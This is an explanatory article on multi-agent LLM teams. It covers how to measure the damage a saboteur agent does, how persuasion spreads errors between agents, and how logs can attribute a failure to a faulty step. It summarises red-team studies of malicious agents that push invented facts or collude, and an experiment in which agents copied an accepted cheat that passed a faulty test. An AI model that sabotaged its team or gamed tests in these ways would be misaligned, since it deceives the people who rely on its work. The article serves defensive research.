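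If the fifth agent always votes wrong, the team is right only when at least three of the other four are right. This happens with probability 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.819. If the adversary's arguments also lower each teammate's accuracy to 70%, the probability falls to 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.652.

The rows match the reference run, the idle run, the pinned attack and the free attack. The team therefore loses 4.6 percentage points to missing work, 7.7 to active obstruction and 16.8 to the teammates' reaction.

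The reaction loss is bigger than the other two together, although each teammate became only 10 points less accurate, because the wrong vote has already used up most of the team's margin for error. With an honest fifth agent, the same drop to 70% would leave the team right 86.3% of the time, a loss of 7.9 points. The other 8.9 points of the reaction loss come from the interaction between the wrong vote and the teammates' lower accuracy, which pinning to the reference run counts as part of the reaction.

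The calculation also assumes that the teammates make errors independently, but an adversary may persuade all of them on the same questions. Suppose it persuades all four to answer wrongly on one question in eight and has no effect on the rest. Each teammate is still right 70% of the time, but the team is right 71.7% of the time, so the reaction loss is 10.2 points instead of 16.8. The investigator therefore needs the teammates' answers to each question, not just their average accuracy.

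### Record every answer, then recount

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, the study in which a saboteur barely lowered its team's performance, uses a procedure suitable for separating wrong votes from persuasion. Each agent first answers alone. The agents then share their answers, discuss them for four rounds in random speaking order, and answer again separately. The team's answer is the majority of these final answers.

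An investigator can run this procedure on the same questions with a loyal fifth agent and with the adversary, and save every answer. The pinned attack then needs no further discussion. The investigator takes the teammates' final answers from the loyal discussion, adds the adversary's wrong vote and counts again. Leaving out the fifth vote gives the idle run. Here is an invented question on which agent E is the one that turns malicious:

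| Votes counted | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal discussion | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Same answers, but E votes wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Discussion with the adversary | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

E's wrong vote alone would not have changed the result. The team got the question wrong because C also voted wrong, so the loss on this question is a reaction loss. But C might have answered differently by chance, and repeating the loyal discussion shows how often that happens.

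Honest discussion also changes answers, so comparing the teammates' final answers with the ones they gave before any discussion cannot replace the loyal discussion. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models acting as judges debated with no adversary present, and when they disagreed at first, the correct one gave in to wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of cases. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce such changes. Discussion can also help a lot. In the two-model debates of *CRAwDAD* (2025), models that disagreed at first changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

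A count of teammates that went from right to wrong can therefore mislead in two ways. It includes some that would also have gone wrong in a loyal discussion, and it leaves out those that started and stayed wrong but would have been corrected in a loyal discussion.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests whether an agent that first answers a two-option question correctly switches to the wrong answer after contact with another agent, with fixed and replayed messages as controls. If a replayed message does as much harm as a live partner, the agent is reacting to the text itself. If the live partner does more harm, the difference comes from the exchange, for instance because the partner can answer objections.

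### Infected agents keep spreading the error

In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) define an infected agent as a teammate that was right before contact with the adversary and wrong afterwards. They argue that most defences overlook infected agents because those defences sort agents only into attackers and harmless ones. An infected agent can keep repeating the error after the attacker has been dealt with.

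To test this, they let attackers act for one round and then compared three responses: no defence, treating only the attackers, and treating the infected agents as well. They measured attack success as the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly. After three rounds, attack success was higher when they treated only the attackers than when they treated both groups. The gap was 11% for attacks through an agent's memory and 30% for attacks through its tools. Attack success also grew between the first and third rounds, by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks.

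This design can isolate the part of the teammates' reaction that outlasts the adversary. Once the attackers are disabled, any further harm has to come from what their teammates have already taken in. The size of the gap is a less certain measure of infection, because in Zhou and colleagues' full defence a language model checks the infected agents' replies and removes malicious content, which might also correct ordinary mistakes.

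The share of wrong agents also differs from the team's loss. In teams of 20 without any defence, attack success rose from 15.1% to 20.9% over three rounds, or about one more wrong agent per team. One more wrong vote rarely changes the majority in a team of 20, but it can often do so in a team of five.

### How much of the damage is persuasion?

Adversaries can do a lot of harm while persuading few of their teammates. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each task with and without an attack, keeping the model, random seed and number of debate rounds the same. In one test, three of five agents colluded to promote the same wrong answer. The team failed 28.30% of the tasks it had answered correctly without the attack, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

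Each team had two honest agents, so at most about 7% of tasks could have contained such a switch. Most of the lost tasks must have gone wrong without one. The test therefore comes close to showing a direct loss by itself, although it doesn't count honest agents that the attack kept from correcting an early mistake.

The colluders had a majority, so it is more surprising that they didn't win nearly every time. However, a separate agent, the orchestrator, decides after reading everyone's final answers and reasons, rather than simply counting votes. It seems to have sided with the two honest agents quite often. The orchestrator's choices count as reactions only if the investigator treats it as a teammate.

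Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, separate votes from persuasion more directly. They gave a false passage to one, two or three agents in a three-agent debate. They compared the result with a majority vote among three answers produced separately, with the same number of answers coming from a model that had read the passage. The agents can't persuade each other in the plain vote, so it measures the direct loss, and the difference between the two results measures the effect of discussion.

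With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the plain vote. On a set of moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested. Without misinformation, the two methods gave indistinguishable results in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the gap on the moral questions is probably a reaction loss. In the plain vote, the two informed agents could outvote the misinformed one, but in the debate the misinformed agent could change their answers.

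The misinformed agents weren't unusually persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it switched to that agent's answer no more often than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent. But misinformed agents disagreed much more often, in 50% to 93% of their pairings, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents. They therefore had more chances to change another agent's answer, and sometimes did.

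With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the plain vote by up to 24 points, though one of the three models did not always benefit. This result probably doesn't carry over to malicious agents, because pointing out an error can change a misinformed agent's vote but not that of an adversary that means to vote wrong.

### Structure changes the size of the loss

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, placed one malicious agent in teams running on GPT-4o-mini and tested four kinds of sabotage. The agent could push a plausible but inferior solution, present invented facts as common knowledge, steer the team towards a slightly different question, or delay the work with needless detail.

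They tested three team structures. In decentralised teams, equal members discussed the task and voted. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and another agent checked the result. Layered teams had an analyst at the top, solvers below it and a checking agent at the bottom. The table shows the percentage of tasks the teams solved in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Structure | No attack | Inferior solution | Invented facts | Different question | Delay |
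|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 84 | 74 | 55 | 51 | 77 |
| Centralised | 72 | 67 | 61 | 56 | 70 |
| Layered | 76 | 72 | 66 | 62 | 73 |

The two worst attacks lowered the scores of decentralised teams by 29 and 33 points, but those of centralised teams by only 11 and 16. The decentralised teams had started 12 points higher, so they also had more points to lose. Under these attacks they scored 5 or 6 points below the centralised teams, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 tasks per condition.

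The ranking of the structures changes with the task, so these results don't show that any one structure is generally safest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, layered teams lost 25 points when steered towards a different question, while decentralised teams lost 7 and centralised teams lost 6.

All of these figures are total losses, but one further test points to the teammates' reaction. With the different-question attack and two rounds of discussion, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. If the adversary only voted wrong, a larger team should lose less. When teammates are right 80% of the time, replacing an honest voter with a wrong one lowers accuracy by 25.6 points in a team of three, 12.3 in a team of five and only 6.6 in a team of seven. Something other than the adversary's own vote must have grown with the team, and misled teammates are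 an obvious candidate. But *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that larger teams fell further behind their best member even without a saboteur. To measure the reaction, an investigator would need the accuracy of loyal teams of each size.

Xie and colleagues also tried removing the malicious agent when it was pushing inferior solutions. This helped with knowledge questions and arithmetic, but it lowered HumanEval accuracy in all three structures, so the agent seems to have done more good than harm on the programming tasks.

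### When the adversary has no vote

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so it would make subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. Systems in which agents pass work along a chain lost 23.7 points on average. Flat systems, where all agents talk to each other, lost 10.5. Hierarchical systems, where some agents discuss and another oversees them, lost 5.5.

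In all six systems, the faulty agent never gave the final answer. It had no vote, so its errors could affect the result only through another agent. Whether the loss counts as part of its teammates' reactions depends on what the investigator holds fixed.

Suppose a coder hands its program to a tester, which submits it. If pinning forces the tester to submit the same program as in the reference run, the faulty code is never submitted, and the whole loss counts as reaction. If pinning only forces the tester to repeat its decision to approve, the faulty code is submitted, and the whole loss counts as direct. The second choice makes more sense here, because a tester that approves everything has not changed its behaviour. The investigator should say which choice applies.

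The avoidable loss doesn't depend on this choice, and Huang and colleagues' results put a lower limit on it. Self-collaboration, one of the chains, solved 76.2% of HumanEval problems normally and 43.3% when its coder had faulty instructions. When the researchers also told the agents to challenge the work they received, it solved 70.7%. At least 27.4 of the 32.9 lost percentage points were therefore avoidable without adding an agent. Adding an inspector to check every message raised the share of problems solved to 75.0%, which is the basis for their claim to have recovered 96.4% of the loss.

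Some inserted errors improved the result. In one example, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake, and the researchers inserted another. A second agent noticed the inserted mistake and asked for a correction, and the coder fixed both. A debate system running on GPT-3.5 improved by up to 12.1% on a text-evaluation task when the researchers inserted errors. In these cases, the benefit of the teammates' reaction outweighed the harm from the errors, so the total loss was negative.

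The reaction can also fail for a trivial reason. In another example, an agent noticed a bug in some code but accepted the same code when it came with a comment claiming that the bug had been fixed. Such comments could mislead all six systems.

### Why one saboteur did so little damage

The teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* discussed openly as equals, much like the decentralised teams that lost up to 33 points on HumanEval. But their performance hardly fell when one member received the worst possible ranking of 15 survival items and instructions to make the team do worse, so team structure alone can't explain the difference.

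One likely reason is how the tasks are scored. A ranking gets partial credit, so moving one item by two places adds little error, while a program with one wrong line may fail all its tests. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Faulty agents lowered scores by 22.6 points on programming and 9.9 on mathematics, but only 5.4 on evaluating texts and 4.7 on translation, where a slightly worse answer can still score well. Xie and colleagues also found smaller losses on multiple-choice questions than on programming for most attacks that misled the team. But a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so partial credit can't be the whole explanation.

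The saboteur may also have been too obvious. The worst possible ranking is easy to reject, whereas the malicious agents in *Who's the Mole?* had instructions to sound reasonable. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results of three systems, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

The evidence that the saboteur was harmless is also fairly thin. The teams used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, with only three runs per condition, so chance could hide a moderate loss. The researchers suggest that compromise diluted the saboteur's opinion. The answers recorded before and after discussion could show whether it did, but the saboteur results cover only the team's final error, which measures the total loss.

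These explanations are plausible guesses, because no study has changed only the scoring or only the saboteur's subtlety.

### Cheating after a teammate's cheat was accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolates the teammates' reaction better than any of these studies, although it measures cheating instead of lost reward. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test.

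Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In that experiment, the cheats in the record came from live teammates. In others, Vaid wrote the record in advance and changed one thing at a time. This fixes the cheater's action, because the cheater can't respond to the other agents. Apart from chance, any difference in results between two records must then come from the agents that read them.

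These comparisons show that an accepted cheat in the record caused only part of the cheating. Without one, 44% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, and adding one raised this to 96%. The 44% is high mainly because the team instructions included a sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Comparing the 96% with the 7% for agents working alone would therefore attribute an effect of the instructions to the cheater.

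The agents also cheated without anyone persuading them. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. All 84 agents copied a cheat from a teammate, and 72 of 84 still copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. They seem to have reacted mostly to the working code and to the label showing that the system had accepted it.

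How often agents copied a cheat depended on its label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest teammate used the chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, and 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted.

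Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the planted records, because most of the cheating neighbours had started cheating on their own. Agents near each other may have cheated for a shared reason, such as seeing honest programs fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

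The effect lasted beyond the first problem, but mostly within the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The reaction also depended on the model, as the same planted cheat led almost every agent to cheat in one team and none in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

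To calculate a reaction loss from these cheating rates, an investigator would have to choose the team reward carefully, because the automatic check accepts a cheat and rejects a correct program. A team that copies the cheat has a negative reaction loss if the reward is the share of programs that pass the visible tests, since copying raises its score, but a positive one if the reward counts only correct programs that follow the rules.

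## Identify the responsible agent when only a log exists

An investigator may have only the transcript of a failed run and be unable to repeat it, for example because the websites the team used have changed. In automated failure attribution, a program, usually a language model, reads the transcript and names the agent and the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined this task and introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark's teams contain no saboteur, only language-model agents that make honest mistakes. The same methods could help find a saboteur, but their usual definition of fault leaves out the teammates' reaction.

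### The decisive error

A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. To test a step, we imagine that everything before it stays the same, that the agent acts correctly at that step, and that the later steps adjust. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the earliest one counts as the answer:

answer = the earliest (agent, step) whose correction turns failure into success

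Researchers differ on how the later steps adjust. In Zhang and colleagues' version, those steps change "to ensure correctness". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets the rest of the run unfold from the correction. The difference matters when a teammate would have made a fatal mistake later anyway. The early step can still be decisive in the first version, because the teammate also acts correctly, but not in the second, because the run fails again. Both versions concern a step's total effect rather than its direct effect, since teammates can respond to the correction.

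Researchers score the answers by agent accuracy, the share of logs where the method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share where it names the exact step. If a method picks the right agent but the wrong message from that agent, it scores only on agent accuracy.

### Who&When and its first scores

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Of these logs, 126 have at most ten steps, and an algorithm assembled a separate team for each. The other 58 run to as many as 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents such as a web browser and a file reader.

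Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until they all agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average, the best result for identifying agents. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, it found 14.2% of the decisive steps, the best result for identifying steps. On the longest logs, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

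The methods did better at finding the agent that failed most often across many logs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent in the Magentic-One logs. Counting failures by agent could help find a saboteur that acts in many runs, but the investigator would need the same count for a loyal team, since a web-browsing agent makes many mistakes even when it is loyal.

### The best results of 2026

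Newer models do much better. The GPT-4o rows below come from Zhang and colleagues' tests in which the model was also given the correct answer to the question. The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Who reads the log | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
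|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The newer models' scores on long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which each log would be worth 3.6 percentage points. The differences between these three models therefore mean little, but their improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

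Other researchers improved the method instead of the model. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first has a model list suspicious steps and graph how the steps depend on each other. The model picks one suspicious step, then checks the steps connected to it by estimating how much correcting each one would have improved the outcome. Averaged over six models, this method found 44.8% of decisive steps in short logs and 20.7% in long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method. Liao and colleagues also trace how an error spreads and look for loops in which agents keep repeating the same failed action. They beat the previous best step accuracy by 4.40 points on short logs and 3.45 on long ones.

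Both methods use a language model to simulate the corrections instead of rerunning the task. This is a weakness because the judges in Lu and colleagues' tests badly mispredicted how teams would perform without one of their members.

Filtering the log helps too. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 50.0% in identifying the faulty step after removing irrelevant details from the log. Without the filter, the same method's step accuracy was 8.1 points lower. But a complicated method may add little to a good model. *BLADE* (2026) found 57.6% of faulty steps, averaged over five sets of logs, while a model simply given the whole log found 52.0%.

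The highest step accuracy comes from a specially trained model. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to combine evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it. On TracerTraj, an automatically labeled benchmark, the network identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 54.3% and 32.7%.

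### Small models detect more than they report

Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activity of seven small open-weight models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to recognise the faulty step. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best of three ways of asking gave a step accuracy of 14.3% on short logs, while the probe reached 47.6%. On long logs, asking gave 7.1% and the probe 28.6%.

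They then identified the parts of each network that focus on the faulty step and used them to steer the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's own accuracy to 30.2% on short logs and 10.7% on long ones.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information that their answers don't reflect. This is probably true to some extent, but the probe was trained on labelled logs, while the models answered without that training. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning where errors usually occur or how annotators tend to label them. The tests also don't show whether large models have the same gap.

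### Missing inputs and disputed labels

Some of the low scores are due to incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer could not reliably identify the fault from the agents' outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When cases.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs, with each agent's full input, its tool calls and a system that others can rerun. With the complete record, an agent that searched the log identified 30.3% of the decisive steps and 65.9% of the responsible agents. Without the inputs and the description of the team, these figures fell to about 17% and 54%. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3% but hardly changed agent accuracy.

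The labels are also uncertain. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to independently mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and a single expert marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. If one expert thinks the team should have searched the web first and another thinks writing code was fine, they will fault different steps.

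In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score a model on how closely its ranking matches this one. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked three times per log, scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combinations of models from different companies scored higher.

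They argue that models seemed bad at this task only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. This seems only partly right. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the clear ones, so it missed about half of the steps even when the label was clear. A model's answer may also match those of several experts and still be wrong about what would have made the run succeed.

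### When a teammate gives in to the adversary

An invented transcript shows how the earliest-error rule treats a reaction. A team must find out how many seats a theatre has. The team earns 1 point for the right answer, 550, and 0 for any other.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Passes on the question |
| 2 | Checker | Counts 550 seats on the seating plan |
| 3 | Researcher (the adversary) | Falsely claims that a renovation raised the number to 650 |
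| 4 | Checker | Drops its own count and submits 650 |

If the Researcher had told the truth at step 3, the Checker would have submitted 550. If the Checker had kept its count at step 4, the team would also have been right. Both errors are decisive, so the rule selects the earlier one. The correct answer on a benchmark like Who&When would be "Researcher, step 3", and a method that named the Checker would score zero.

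Dividing the loss instead attributes all of it to the Checker's reaction. In the reference run, with a loyal Researcher, the Checker submits 550. If we keep the false claim but make the Checker submit 550 anyway, the team still earns its point, so the direct loss is 0 and the reaction loss is 1. The rule identifies the agent to remove, but a designer who relied on it would miss that the Checker gives up correct results too easily. The degree of responsibility is 1 for both agents, because correcting either one alone would have prevented the loss.

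The Checker is responsible under TraceElephant's definition. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, so if a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, that agent is at fault. Two benchmarks could therefore mark opposite answers as correct for the same transcript. Under TraceElephant's definition, a saboteur would also escape blame whenever a checker should have caught the sabotage.

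A second liar can also hide the first, as in the example of the two saboteurs who blocked one gate. If another adversary repeats the claim about the renovation, and either claim alone would convince the Checker, then step 3 is no longer decisive and the Checker's last step is the only decisive one.

When no single correction would save the run, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would help most. In one of their cases, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of a programming language's commands, and the orchestrator passed them on unchecked. Three steps later, an assistant made up a solution from them. Wang and colleagues judged that correcting either of the earlier steps would have helped without fully solving the problem, so they chose the assistant's step, which was itself a reaction to bad information.

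### What naming several agents would add

Jiang and colleagues define the full answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its faulty steps and kinds of mistakes. For the theatre team, the answer would be the Researcher at step 3 for a false claim and the Checker at step 4 for dropping a correct result. A designer could then remove the Researcher and retrain the Checker. The investigator would also know that there was a teammate's reaction to measure. However, Jiang and colleagues measured their model's accuracy on a test with only one faulty agent and one faulty step per log.

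A set of names does not show how the errors are connected. The Checker might have dropped its count for a reason unrelated to the Researcher's claim, in which case it isn't an infected agent. Liao and colleagues' graph could show the connection, since it marks where an error begins, spreads, changes form or gets corrected. They use the graph only to choose a single step, but an investigator could report the whole path. The path would still not show how much reward the team lost because of each agent's behaviour.

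### Rerun from the suspected step

A log can suggest a false cause because of how someone chose the test cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks on AI agents in a safety benchmark reached the agent through a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

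Rerunning the task from an altered step is a better test of a suspicion. Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, does this in four stages:

1. It splits the log wherever the team made a new plan, because each attempt may have failed for its own reason.
2. A language model names a suspected step in each attempt.
3. The model writes a correction, such as a clearer instruction or a different plan.
4. The system returns to the state just before that step, makes the change and runs on from there. It does this three times, because the agents' answers vary.

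The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is partly validated if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs and get clearly further than before, and refuted if they carry it out without getting much further. All other results are inconclusive. Ma and colleagues tested 234 attempts by Magentic-One teams on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Attempts | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
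|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that the web browser had failed to find a file. The correction was an instruction to open the file, which the browser had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the correction was an instruction to jump to the end of a page, but the browser had no tool for that. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

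A successful correction does not prove that the original step caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a correction that works may not be at the earliest cause. A very good instruction could rescue a run that had gone wrong elsewhere, or the rerun may succeed by luck. An investigator should therefore also rerun the task from the same step without the correction and compare the success rates.

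For the theatre team, correcting either step 3 or step 4 would succeed. Correcting step 4 is also the pinned attack. DoVer could not make either change directly because it edits only the orchestrator's plans and instructions. Looking for a saboteur requires a system that can change any agent's messages.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp list other changes that could show why the Checker gave in. The investigator could attribute the same claim to a different source, replace it with a harmless message of the same length, or insert the claim into a run where nobody lied. In one study they cite, moving an identical wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and an outside source changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

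Changing a message does not undo what the adversary did to the environment. If the Researcher had also altered the seating plan, the Checker would still find the wrong number there after the investigator removed the false claim. The rerun would then have to start before the Researcher altered the plan.

### What to log

Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for their reruns, because a list of messages is not enough to restore a run. They had to run the teams again and collect new failures. A team's designer can avoid this by saving enough from the start. As with simulated teams, the log needs every action (here, each message and tool call with its result) and the reward with the rule for computing it. A team of language models also needs the following:

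| What to save | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent read at each step, including its instructions | To see whether a teammate had read the adversary's claim before it changed its answer |
| Each agent's answer before and after it reads the others' messages | To see who changed their mind, and when |
| Each agent's role, model version, settings and tools, and the system's code | To rebuild the team and check whose job it was to catch an error |
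| A copy of the environment at each step, including its position in any random sequence | To restart from any step with common random numbers |
| The same records for a run with a loyal agent in the suspect's place | To know what the teammates would otherwise have done |

A designer who has saved everything else can do the loyal run after a failure, though a language model hosted by another company may have changed or disappeared by then. If only the messages remain and the team decided by simple vote, an investigator can recount without the suspect's vote. For most other teams, the messages can offer evidence of who was at fault, but not of how much of the loss came from the teammates' reaction.
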